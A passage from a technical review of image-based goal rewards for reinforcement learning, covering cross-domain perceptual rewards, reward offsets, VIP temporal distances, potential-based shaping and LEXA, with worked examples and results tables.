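Srinivas and colleagues had found it better to pass the negative distance through an exponential, as Edwards and colleagues did, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. When they also ended the episode whenever the humanoid fell, it moved close to a side wall and balanced there for the whole episode instead of walking to the goal. This looks like the survival bias in the 2016 games. Srinivas and colleagues fixed it by adding an explicit reward for staying upright, which they phased out during training.

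### General-purpose encoders have the same weaknesses

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested whether distances in the embeddings of pretrained encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, indicate which way a goal lies. For each of a set of recorded frames from a simulated maze, they picked two neighbouring frames, one of which was actually closer to the goal. They then checked whether that frame also had the smaller embedding distance to the goal. Random guessing would pick the closer frame half the time.

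Sakib and colleagues tested six representations: raw pixels, DINOv2, CLIP, the similar SigLIP, the video-trained V-JEPA 2, and an encoder trained on the task's own recordings. The representations were right 85% to 98% of the time when the goal was one move away (roughly the distance covered in five time steps), but only 52% to 65% of the time when it was six moves away. Accuracy fell with raw pixels just as it did with the trained encoders, so they blame the comparison of whole images across walls and corridors rather than any particular network. This doesn't contradict the gains Nair and colleagues found on an open table, where an object can usually move straight towards its goal.

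*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) finds a similar plateau. In a trained embedding, the average distance between two views rose from 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart to 20.6 at 80 to 100 units, then fell slightly to 19.9 at 150 to 300. An agent with this reward would have little reason to start moving toward the goal from the far end of the arena, and might even get more reward by moving away.

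Sakib and colleagues also compared how much the robot's arm and the object it handles affect the distance between images. In nine simulated manipulation tasks, they either moved only the robot's hand by 5 cm or left only the object off target by the margin that separates success from failure. In raw pixels, moving the hand changed the distance 6 to 35 times as much as displacing the object. For the trained encoders, the ratio was mostly between 2 and 16, although the two changes had equal effects with CLIP on one task. A robot rewarded for reducing these distances could therefore gain more from copying the arm's pose in the goal image than from finishing the task.

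Unlike the VAE that leaves out the white square, the DINOv2 embedding did contain the object's position, since a linear formula applied to its features could locate the object to within the success margin. But differences in the arm swamped that information in the Euclidean distance. A better encoder might therefore not help much if the comparison still gives every difference equal weight.

Some designs use the distance only near the goal, where it is most reliable. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the observation's embedding is within a set distance of the goal's, and 0 otherwise. This keeps a misleading distance from steering the agent over long stretches, but the agent again has to find the goal largely by luck.

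### Scoring a robot with its own encoder

In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose scoring only the end of each attempt, using parts that many robots already have. Their robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This model contains a visual encoder, and its training data includes successful demonstrations. They propose freezing a copy of the encoder and using the final frames of those demonstrations as same-domain goal images.

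The comparator scales every embedding to length 1 and finds the k frames in the bank nearest to the robot's final observation. If d is the average squared distance to these frames, the score is

s = e^(−d/τ).

The number τ controls how strict the score is. A cosine similarity of 0.99 to the nearest frames gives d = 0.02, and one of 0.90 gives d = 0.2. With τ = 0.1 the scores are 0.82 and 0.14, but with τ = 1 they are 0.98 and 0.82, which leaves much less difference between a good result and a doubtful one. Schaffer and colleagues would choose τ separately for each task.

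The formula closely resembles the one from 2016, but the robot would receive the score only once, when the attempt ends, so it could not collect more by continuing. Schaffer and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate progress to later work, because similarity to the final picture usually doesn't rise steadily during a correct attempt. They may also take the lowest score over several closing frames to avoid rewarding a lucky moment. Using a bank of many frames also allows a cube to lie anywhere in a container without reducing the robot's reward.

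The hardware is a COMAU Racer 3, a six-axis industrial arm, with a gripper and a USB camera that views the scene from outside. The researchers recorded 245 demonstrations of placing a small green cube in a container and adapted an existing model, OpenVLA, to the task. The resulting policy succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. Eight of the 22 failures occurred mainly because the arm did not centre itself on the object.

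These figures describe the policy before any training on the new reward. Schaffer and colleagues have proposed that training but not yet tested it. They plan to keep the policy fixed and train a second controller that makes small corrections to its movements. They would compare this with the same training using human scores and using another visual reward, and have people judge the outcomes without seeing the scores.

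The plain version may not work well. OpenVLA's encoder combines DINOv2 and SigLIP, and Sakib and colleagues found that both gave the arm too much weight. The cube is small, so a cube held just above the container may look almost the same to the encoder as a cube inside it. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) also argues that pretrained encoders fail to turn subtle changes in a particular scene into distinct changes in distance, so it trains a new encoder on the scene.

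Schaffer and colleagues plan to test such near misses, including cubes beside the container and cubes still in the gripper. They aim to accept at least 90% of real successes and at most 2% of failures. The basic version would set the threshold using successful examples alone. If that proves unreliable, a second version would use a small set of labelled successes and failures, which would require some of the human labelling the method is meant to avoid.

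## Cross-Domain Perceptual Rewards: learning to match two kinds of image

The comparators described so far treat both images in the same way, which works as long as the images share some visible structure. The sign-language letter B looks nothing like a blue room in a maze, so comparing their edges or pixels is of little use. Only a convention connects them, and a comparator has to learn it from examples.

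Edwards and colleagues built such a comparator in 2017 and called its output a Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward. They adapted the design from Harwath, Torralba and Glass, who had used deep learning to match images with recordings of spoken captions. Each recording went into the network as a spectrogram, an image with time along one side, pitch along the other, and loudness shown as brightness. Edwards and colleagues expected the same approach to match an agent's observation with almost any kind of picture that identifies a goal.

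### Two encoders and a hinge loss

The comparator has two encoders, one for the observation G and one for the cross-domain goal image Ĝ. They have the same architecture but separate weights, so each can specialise in its own kind of picture. The reward is the dot product of their outputs:

R(G, Ĝ) = Φ(G) · Φ̂(Ĝ).

Training requires matched pairs, each with an observation of a finished goal and a cross-domain image of the same goal. At each training step, the program picks two pairs at random, say a blue room with the letter B and a green room with the letter G. If we number these pairs 1 and 2, the loss is

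max(0, R(G₂, Ĝ₁) − R(G₁, Ĝ₁) + 1) + max(0, R(G₁, Ĝ₂) − R(G₁, Ĝ₁) + 1).

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the matched pair scores at least 1 more than each mismatched pair. It is two-sided because one term swaps the observation and the other swaps the goal image.

Suppose the blue room scores 2.0 with the letter B. The green room scores 1.4 with the letter B, and the blue room scores 0.7 with the letter G. The first term is 1.4 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.4. The second is 0.7 − 2.0 + 1 = −0.3, which counts as 0, so the loss is 0.4. Training then raises the 2.0 and lowers the 1.4 until they are at least 1 apart. The loss doesn't push the 0.7 lower, because it is already more than 1 below the 2.0.

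The loss depends only on differences between scores. If every score went up by 5, the loss would stay the same, so training doesn't determine whether the rewards are positive or negative. The loss also involves only observations that appear in the training pairs. Both facts matter for the maze results.

### A maze and a piano

In the maze task, the agent moves up, down, left or right through a randomly generated maze with one to three rooms, coloured green, blue or yellow. It has to reach the room of the right colour and stay there. The goal image is either a photograph of a hand signing the colour's first letter, taken from an existing gesture dataset, or a spectrogram of a voice saying, for example, "Go to the blue room". The hand-written reward used for comparison is 1 in the correct room and 0 elsewhere, and computing it requires the room's coordinates.

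In the music task, the agent plays a synthesised piano. It chooses one of seven keys and either a whole or a half note, then observes a spectrogram of the resulting sound. If each bar holds one whole note or two half notes, there are 7 + 49 = 56 possible bars and 56⁴, or about 9.8 million, possible four-bar songs. The goal image is either a spectrogram of the song on a synthesised guitar or a picture of its sheet music. The hand-written reward is the percentage of notes the agent played correctly.

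Edwards and colleagues also trained agents with goal images from the same domain as the agents' observations. The reward was the negative Euclidean distance between learned features of the observation and of the goal image. These agents served as a comparison because they also learned from a picture but didn't have to translate between domains.

### Retrieving the right goal

Training an agent for every possible goal would take too long, so Edwards and colleagues introduced a quicker test, called goal retrieval accuracy. The comparator scores an observation it has not seen against different goal images, and the test checks whether the correct image gets the highest score. They ran the test on 5,000 unseen pairs for each type of goal.

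| Goal image | Retrieval accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Handshape | 0.98 | 0.342 |
| Spoken command | 0.986 | 0.342 |
| Guitar spectrogram | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| Sheet music | 0.888 | 0.002 |

The music comparators arguably learned more than the maze comparators, although Edwards and colleagues consider the music results clearly worse. Chance is about one in three in the maze, which has only three colours, but one in 500 for the songs. The result for spoken commands is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers recorded a single command for each colour and varied its pitch to produce the rest. The "unseen" commands were therefore altered copies of the same three recordings, and the test doesn't show whether the comparator would work for another speaker.

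A more basic limitation is that retrieval fixes the observation and varies the goal, whereas an agent has a fixed goal and varies what it observes. Suppose the comparator gave these scores:

| | Letter B | Letter G |
|---|---|---|
| Blue room | 5 | 3 |
| Green room | 6 | 8 |

Retrieval accuracy is perfect here, because the blue room scores highest with B and the green room with G. But an agent with the letter B as its goal would get a reward of 6 in the green room and only 5 in the blue one, so it would go to the wrong room. The hinge loss does penalise these scores, through the term that swaps the observation.

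### What the agents learned

Edwards and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks, the same kind of agent as in 2016, on two mazes and two songs. Every maze episode lasted 1,000 steps, because ending it when the agent reached the goal would have required knowing where the goal was. They measured how much of each episode the agent spent in the correct room.

The agent did well in both mazes with the spoken command, but in only one with the handshape. It failed in the maze where it had to get from the green room to the blue room, even though the handshape comparator had scored 0.98 on retrieval.

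In the music task, the researchers rewarded the agent only after it had played all four bars, to avoid the positive circuits that Knox and Stone had described, in which an agent keeps collecting rewards without finishing. The first song had five notes, and with either type of goal image the agents got up to 75% of the notes right. The second song had six notes, and the agents did worse. In one version of the paper, Edwards and colleagues report that the agent with sheet music learned a policy worse than random, but in the July 2017 version they describe both types of goal as much better than random. The sheet music result for the second song is therefore uncertain.

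### Why the hallway was attractive

Edwards and colleagues investigated the maze failure by placing the agent at every location and mapping the rewards. For both types of goal, the rewards were highest in the correct room. But the handshape comparator also gave intermediate rewards in the hallways, and they suggest that these kept the agent from reaching the room.

Every observation in the training pairs shows a goal, and a hallway is never a goal, so the loss doesn't constrain the score of a hallway view. Such a view may share many features with a view of a room, which would make an intermediate score unsurprising. The spoken-command comparator had the same gap in its training and its agent still succeeded, so an unconstrained score isn't always harmful.

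An intermediate reward can be enough to make the agent stay where it is. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is in a hallway that pays 0.5 at every step. If it stays forever, its return is

0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0.

The correct room pays 1 at every step, but it is eight steps away and each step on the route pays 0.1. Going there and staying gives

0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁸)/(1 − 0.9) + 0.9⁸ × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.57 + 4.30 = 4.87.

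The best policy is to stay in the hallway, even though the comparator gives the room twice the reward. If the room were seven steps away, going there would be worth 5.30, so the agent should leave the hallway.

More generally, let h be the reward in the hallway, l the reward on each step of the route, g the reward in the room, and n the number of steps. Staying is better when

γⁿ < (h − l)/(g − l).

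In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Edwards and colleagues used in 2016, the room would have to be at least 81 steps away before staying was better. So unless the maze was large or the hallway's reward was nearly as high as the room's, the room may have had the higher return, and the agent may have failed because it didn't explore enough to discover this. It would have had to leave a place with a decent reward and cross an area with a low one, and an agent that explores by occasional random moves rarely gets that far. Edwards and colleagues wrote of "locally suboptimal policies", which is compatible with both explanations.

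### Would rewards below zero have helped?

The same-domain comparator also gave intermediate rewards in the hallways. Edwards and colleagues argued that these would not create positive cycles, since none of the rewards was greater than 0. This suggests that subtracting a constant from the handshape rewards until they are all negative would be an easy fix.

In the hallway example, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which choice is better. Staying in the hallway now gives a reward of −0.5 per step, for a return of −5.00. Going to the room gives −0.9 per step on the way and 0 once there, for a return of −5.13. Staying is still better by the same margin of 0.13.

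This holds for any constant and any set of policies, provided that every episode has the same length. Adding b to each reward in an episode of T steps adds

b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

to the return, whatever the agent does. If the episode never ends, the sum is b/(1 − γ), which is also the shift that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) derives. Since every policy gains or loses the same amount, their order can't change. The condition for staying in the hallway leads to the same conclusion, because it contains only differences between rewards.

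All maze episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so whether the rewards were positive or negative cannot have determined which policy was best. If the same-domain reward for the hallway had fallen at the same relative point between the rewards for the route and the room, staying in the hallway would have been just as good.

The sign does matter if the agent can end the episode early. The next table repeats the hallway example and adds a version where the episode ends after the agent collects its first reward in the room.

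| Constant added to every reward | Stay in the hallway | Go to the room and stay there | Go to the room, where the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.87 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −5.00 | −5.13 | −5.13 |
| −2 | −15.00 | −15.13 | −11.25 |

With the original rewards, the agent does much better by staying than by finishing, as with the half-open drawer. Subtracting 1 makes the room's reward 0, and it no longer matters whether the episode ends. The hallway is still slightly better, even though no reward is above 0. Only the larger penalty makes the room the better choice, because reaching it spares the agent further penalties. So keeping rewards at or below zero isn't enough, even in tasks that end on success.

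A large penalty brings the risk of early failure, as with −D in Flappy Bird. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes this effect in a method that adds γ − 1, a small negative number, to every reward. To cancel it, the method gives a final reward of

γᵀ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

when an episode ends after k steps out of a maximum of T. This equals the discounted sum of γ − 1 over T − k + 1 steps. The agent therefore pays at the end for the penalties it would otherwise have escaped, and no longer benefits from finishing early.

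The sign also matters for exploration. A Q-network's estimates of the return often start near 0. Suppose the agent has tried staying in the hallway but not leaving. With the original rewards, its estimate for staying rises towards 5 while its estimate for leaving is still about 0, so it stays. If we subtract 1 from each reward, the estimate for staying falls towards −5, and leaving looks better because the agent hasn't yet learned how bad it is. Researchers call this optimistic initialisation, and *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses it to explain why a downward shift leads to more exploration and an upward shift to less.

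*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows the effect in a small grid world. A negative shift left the best policy unchanged but helped the agent find it much faster. The shift also beat a standard method that encourages exploration by counting visits. The effect is probably less reliable with images, because a network that lowers its estimate for one view tends to lower its estimates for similar views too, including its estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried.

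Negative rewards may therefore have a real advantage, though for a different reason from the one given in the remark about positive cycles. Subtracting a constant from the handshape rewards and training the agent again could separate the two explanations for the failed maze. Success would suggest that the agent had not explored enough the first time. If the hallway really had the higher return, the agent should still end up there.

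### Training on views that match no goal

Edwards and colleagues proposed fixing this more directly by training the comparator on random observations as well as goals. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *Learning Visual-Audio Representations for Voice-Controlled Robots*. Their robots receive a spoken command or another sound, and the reward is the dot product of the sound's embedding and the current camera image's embedding.

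The training data came from a simulated robot moving at random. Each example paired a camera image with one matching sound and one mismatched sound, and there were 50,000 examples for each task. When the robot was not near any object, the matching sound was silence, so the training data included the equivalent of a hallway, separate from the goals.

The reward could still take intermediate values. In a task where a robot arm had to hover over one of four blocks, the embedding of a view with the gripper just beside a block fell between the embeddings for that block and those for silence. Chang and colleagues see this as an advantage because it guides the arm towards the block. An intermediate reward is harmful only if it is high enough, relative to the goal and the steps in between, to make it worthwhile for the agent to stay where it is.

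On the block task, their agents succeeded in 95.5% to 98% of attempts, depending on the type of sound, compared with 92.5% to 95.5% for agents with hand-tuned rewards. However, their reward during training also compared the command with a sound, supplied by the simulator, that described what the robot was currently looking at. On a harder task with lamps and televisions in simulated living rooms, the comparison of image and command was still useful without this extra term, but the success rate fell from 71% to 61.5%, below the 68% of the agent with the hand-tuned reward.

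Chang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Efficient Visual-Audio Representation with Intuitive Fine-tuning for Voice-Controlled Robots*, treated such views more strictly. They added a classifier that detects whether an image matches any goal. If it doesn't, the program replaces the image's embedding with zeros, so the reward is exactly 0 for every command. In the hallway example, the hallway and the route would then both give a reward of 0, so going to the room would be better from any distance.

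The researchers moved the trained agents to new simulated living rooms and collected about 250 matched pairs in each. After further training with a reward computed from camera images alone, the agents' average success rate rose from 23.2% to 88.4%. The researchers' 2021 method reached 57.9% with the same number of labels. The new version also used a different loss, which compares each item with everything else in a batch, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the zeros.

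A zero reward gives the agent no guidance until it is close to the goal, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge makes long tasks difficult. The agent may never find the goal without intermediate scores, but adding them may lead it to settle in the wrong place. This is a reason to reward progress instead of resemblance.

### Where the pairs come from

Sood's undergraduate thesis on the same method, *Domain Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describes the aim as removing the need to design rewards for visual tasks. The method replaces the reward formula, but someone has to provide matched pairs first.

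Edwards and colleagues generated their matched pairs automatically. For the music task, a program produced random notes and rendered them as piano, guitar and sheet music, so it could pair pictures of the same notes. For the maze, a program needs the colour of the agent's room to pair a view of it with the right letter. The agent's reward needs no internal variables, but the comparator that produces it may have been trained on data labelled using those variables. Without a simulator, people would have to match the pictures by hand. Edwards and colleagues suggested crowd-sourcing real examples, but did not examine how many pairs the comparator needs.

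Later work by Chang and colleagues gives some idea of the effort needed to collect labeled pairs. They spent an hour collecting pairs and training the agent further on a physical robot arm. With 300 labels, its success rate in grasping the requested object rose from 18.8% to 78.8%. But these pairs only updated a comparator already trained in simulation, where labels were plentiful.

In 2023, Chang and colleagues tried replacing the matched pairs with a general-purpose encoder, CLIP. They transcribed each command and used CLIP to compare the text with the camera image. Agents with this reward succeeded in 1.5% of attempts on the block task and 10.8% in the living rooms, while the best agents trained on matched pairs reached 98% and 76.8%. Newer encoders may do better, but on these tasks the examples from the robot's own environment were essential. Researchers have since looked for ways to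 handle cross-domain goals without matched pairs.

Each type of goal image needs its own pairs and its own comparator, so Edwards and colleagues had to train four comparators for their two tasks. They also used a different training algorithm for each task and adjusted the networks, so that the maze encoders output 100 numbers and the music encoders 2,048.

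## Distance to the goal measured in time steps

A comparator based on visual similarity would give too high a score to a key held one centimetre outside its lock. The key looks almost the same as one inside the lock, but a robot may need dozens of small movements to line it up and push it in. The comparator would give too low a score to a fully open drawer if someone had knocked the camera sideways, because the view may differ from the goal image in nearly every pixel even though the robot has nothing left to do.

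Temporal distance is the number of time steps an agent needs to get from one observation to another. By this measure, the key is still far from the goal and the drawer has already reached it, provided the comparator can recognise that only the camera has moved. A robot's arm can usually cross the whole picture in a few steps, so temporal distance gives it less weight than the image distances that Sakib and colleagues tested, which the arm dominated. A network has to learn temporal distance from recordings of events in order, as Florensa and colleagues' embedding did in the ball arena, because two still images don't show how many steps separate them.

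### Values from a frame's place in a video

*Perceptual Values from Observation* (Edwards and Isbell, 2019) uses videos of experts and assumes that each video ends with the task done. It gives a frame n steps from the end the value γⁿ, so the last frame has a value of 1, and trains a network to predict this value from the frame alone. The method needs no rewards, actions or human labels, because the value depends only on the frame's place in the video.

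After training on ten videos of people pouring a liquid, one network produced values that rose as the glass filled in a new video. Another network, trained on mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares, located the goal in new 25-by-25 mazes and gave sensible values to the squares around it.

Edwards calls these perceptual value functions in her dissertation. The videos define the goal, and the functions don't compare an observation with a goal image, so a different task needs different videos. The labels also overstate the distance whenever the expert pauses or takes a detour.

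### From human videos to a goal-image reward

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), a method for training a single encoder meant to work for new goals and new robots. VIP also treats the last frame of a clip as the goal, but it compares that frame with the earlier ones, so the encoder learns a distance between two images.

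Think of the person in the clip as an agent that receives a reward of 0 at the goal frame and −1 at every other frame. From n steps away, the best possible return is

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

VIP uses γ = 0.98, which gives these values:

| Steps to the goal | Value | Gain from moving one step closer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −9.1 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −31.8 | 0.37 |
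| 100 | −43.4 | 0.14 |

The value is a negative step count that levels off at long distances and never falls below −50. Subtracting 1 from Edwards and Isbell's γⁿ and dividing the result by 1 − γ gives the same number, so both methods should rank the frames of a clip in the same order.

The usual next step would be to look for the policy with the highest return, with a penalty for straying too far from what the people in the videos did. This can't be done directly, because videos don't record actions as data. But this optimisation problem has a second form, called its dual, in which the unknown is a value for each frame and goal instead of a policy. The dual involves actions only through their effect on what happens next, which the next frame of the video shows. For the next frame to be an exact substitute for the action, Ma and colleagues have to assume that the same action in the same situation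 always has the same result.

They then use negative embedding distance as the value, so they don't need a separate network to predict it. Let d(o) be the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of a frame o and the goal frame. If o₀ is the first frame of a clip and o′ is the frame after o, the encoder minimises

(1 − γ) × mean d(o₀) + log mean exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o)).

(The paper's main text prints the last two distances with the opposite signs, but its derivation and pseudocode lead to this version.)

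With correct values, d(o) equals 1 + γd(o′), because each frame is one step further from the goal than the next, and the exponent is 0. Suppose the second-to-last frame is at distance 1 from the goal, so the frame before it should be at 1.98. If the encoder places that earlier frame at 1.2 instead, the exponent is 0.78 and the exponential rises from 1 to about 2.2, so training pushes the frame away from the goal. This part of the loss keeps falling as frames move further out, so on its own it would spread them without limit. The first part of the loss prevents this by pulling the start of the clip towards the end.

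Earlier methods, known as time-contrastive learning, pull together frames that are close in time and push apart distant ones. VIP does almost the reverse by pulling the two ends of a clip together and letting the step-by-step rule set the spacing in between. An ablation by Ma and colleagues suggests that this pull matters. An encoder trained only to minimise the squared error in the step-by-step rule did much worse than VIP on tasks where the robot started far from the object.

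The training data came from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The researchers used about 72,000 clips containing 4.3 million frames, none of them chosen for a particular robot task. Any stretch of a clip can be treated as a separate clip, so most frames could serve as a goal at some point in training.

A human hand and a robot may take different numbers of steps to do the same task, but the distance can still work as a reward if it falls as the robot makes progress. On videos of a robot completing tasks, the distance to the last frame rose at 24% of the steps with VIP, 32% with R3M (a time-contrastive encoder trained on the same human videos), and 44% with CLIP. An exact temporal distance would never rise during an efficient attempt, so VIP's distance is an approximation, though a better one than the others.

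### Rewarding the change in distance

VIP's encoder stays fixed while the robot learns. If S(o) is the negative embedding distance between an observation o and the goal image, the reward for moving from o to o′ is S(o′) − S(o), which is positive when the robot gets closer.

In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, the closed drawer was 5.66 from the goal and the half-open drawer 2.24. Pulling the drawer halfway now earns a reward of 3.42, and pulling it the rest of the way earns another 2.24. Leaving it half open earns nothing, and pushing it closed again gives a reward of −3.42. The robot therefore no longer has a reason to leave the drawer half open, which it had when the reward at each step was the cosine similarity.

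Ma and colleagues split this reward into two parts:

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)].

The first part is the raw negative distance, multiplied by 0.02 in VIP's case. The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, an added reward for progress that doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that for any function Φ of the state, called the potential, one can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step and keep the same best policy. If Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the potentials along an attempt, the additions contribute

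(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

All the potentials after the first cancel, and Φ₀ depends only on where the agent started. If an episode stops after T steps, γᵀΦ_T is also left over, so the potential should be 0 wherever an episode ends. VIP's potential is 0 when the observation matches the goal image exactly, but not when a failed episode runs out of time.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, other kinds of added reward can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 example in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If the added reward had been based on a potential, the penalty for riding away would have equalled the reward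 for riding back, apart from the discount.

The best potential would be the optimal value function, as Klassen points out, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. Edwards and Isbell tried something close to this in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. One version of their agent used the learned values as the potential, and the other used them in place of the estimates of future return that an agent normally learns and keeps revising. On levels that were not in the demonstrations, both versions learned faster than an agent without the values. The similar results make sense, since Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates. However, the 1,000 demonstrations came from an agent that had already trained on the game for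 2.5 million steps, presumably with the game's own reward.

*Policy invariance* means that shaping doesn't change which policy is best for the raw distance. That policy may not be the best one for the task. For example, shaping can't correct an embedding that gives the arm too much weight.

Obstacles can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot is at an embedding distance of 3 from its goal, but the only route there first takes it to views at a distance of 6. Leaving costs 3 immediately, and reaching the goal earns 6 when the robot arrives k steps later. The trip is worthwhile only if

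6 × 0.98ᵏ > 3,

which is true for up to 34 steps. Beyond that, the best policy is to stay put. Exact step counts would avoid this trap, because the distance would fall at every step of the shortest route, and no other route could bring the robot closer in the same time. So the benefit of the guarantee depends on how closely the embedding distance follows the true number of steps.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that can change the best policy.

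### Kitchen tasks and twenty demonstrations

Ma and colleagues first tested VIP in a simulated kitchen, where a Franka robot arm had to perform 12 tasks under three camera views. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration from the same view, so it also showed where the arm should end up. The encoder had not been trained on this kitchen, but it only had to compare images from the same kitchen and camera view.

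The baselines were R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of these two learned from labels, and the other, MoCo, did not. All the encoders used the same network architecture, and the reward for each came from distances in its own embedding space.

The first experiment used trajectory optimisation, in which a program plans by comparing possible sequences of actions. By default, it tried 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator before each move and favoured those with the highest total reward. The changes in distance over a sequence add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the program favoured sequences that ended close to the goal image. The experiment therefore tests the embedding and not the shaping.

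With VIP, the program solved about 30% of the tasks. VIP was also the only encoder that allowed much progress when the arm started away from the object. When the program could try more sequences, its success rate with VIP rose to about 45%, while the strongest baselines often got worse. The more thorough search found more ways to get high scores from those baselines without doing the task, a failure known as reward exploitation. VIP held up better across the search budgets tested, though an even more powerful search could find flaws in its distances too.

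In the second experiment, a policy trained by trial and error with VIP's reward and embeddings succeeded 40% of the time. That was the best rate reached during training, so it somewhat overstates the policy's performance. When the policy kept VIP's embeddings but received the simulator's true reward only on success, it solved none of the tasks. The comparison shows the value of rewarding progress before success, but a designer could also have written a reward that does this, and the simulator has one. VIP's rewards correlated strongly with that reward in at least one camera view on 8 of the 12 tasks.

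VIP's advantage most likely comes from training the distance itself. It doesn't seem to come from better image embeddings in general. When policies used the embeddings only as input and learned by copying demonstrations, they succeeded 53.6% of the time with VIP and 55.9% with R3M. The human videos alone don't explain the advantage either, because MoCo and another standard method trained on the same videos gave poor rewards.

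The researchers then moved to a physical Franka arm. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts for closing a drawer. The goal embedding was the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames. The policy learned only by copying the recorded actions, with no practice on the robot. It either weighted all actions equally or gave more weight to those with high rewards from VIP or R3M.

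| Success in 10 trials | VIP, weighted | VIP, equal | R3M, weighted | R3M, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 70% one, but the results for the melon and the towel are hard to explain by chance. VIP's rewards evidently helped pick out the actions that mattered, such as grasping the edge of the towel. An encoder trained with VIP's method on only the robot's own few demonstrations failed on all four tasks, so the large collection of human videos was essential.

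These results are less direct evidence that a goal image can replace a hand-written reward, because people had already shown the robot how to do each task. The score only had to sort their movements, whereas in the simulated kitchen it had to guide a robot that was discovering the movements for itself. A later extension called LIV also allows goals in written language.

### Learning step counts from practice

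An agent can also learn temporal distance from its own experience, which avoids the mismatch between human and robot movements. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), which learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. One policy looks for surprising situations, and another practises reaching images the agent has already seen. After this training, a user can supply a goal image without training the agent again.

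The researchers compared two rewards for the practising policy. One was the cosine similarity between the current state and the goal in the world model's embedding space. The other was the negative of the distance between them, as predicted by a network. They trained this network on pairs of images from the same imagined attempt. If the images were k steps apart and an attempt lasted H steps, the correct distance was k/H. They also used pairs from different attempts and assigned them the maximum distance, because otherwise the network would never have trained on images that were far apart.

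| Success rate | Temporal distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Poses of a walking robot | 36.7% | 73.1% |

Temporal distance worked better when the robot had to move objects, and cosine similarity worked better when the robot had to reach a pose. Mendonca and colleagues attribute the first result to the arm's position, which strongly affects cosine similarity but has little effect on the number of time steps to the goal.

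For the body poses, little besides the robot affects how similar two pictures are, so similarity is a good guide and is available from the start. The agent has to learn temporal distance first, which slows it down. Temporal distance may also be too coarse near the goal, since a robot whose leg is slightly out of place can fail the test while being only a step or two away.

LEXA's step counts depend on how well the agent currently moves. An agent that takes 40 steps to finish a task that needs only 10 will overestimate the distance. Its estimates should become more accurate as it improves, so LEXA keeps retraining the distance network on recent attempts. The same kind of distance can guide a planner that searches through a world model's predictions.

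### Distances that depend on direction

A robot can break an egg in one step but can't put it back together in any number of steps. Euclidean distance can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. If an encoder learns from cooking videos that a broken egg comes just after a whole one, it will place the two close together. A robot that has to deliver a whole egg could then drop it and still appear to be one step from the goal.

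VIP has this limitation because its value is a Euclidean distance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes every change is as easy to undo as to make, but say they saw no effect on performance. That is plausible for their tasks, since a drawer opens about as easily as it closes and a towel can be unfolded. Tasks that are difficult to reverse, such as pouring, cutting and gluing, would be harder tests.

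A quasimetric is an alternative to an ordinary distance in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. It is still never negative, is zero from any point to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct distance. *A space of goals* (2021) shows that when the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step before the goal, the negative of the best possible return is a quasimetric and is generally not symmetric.

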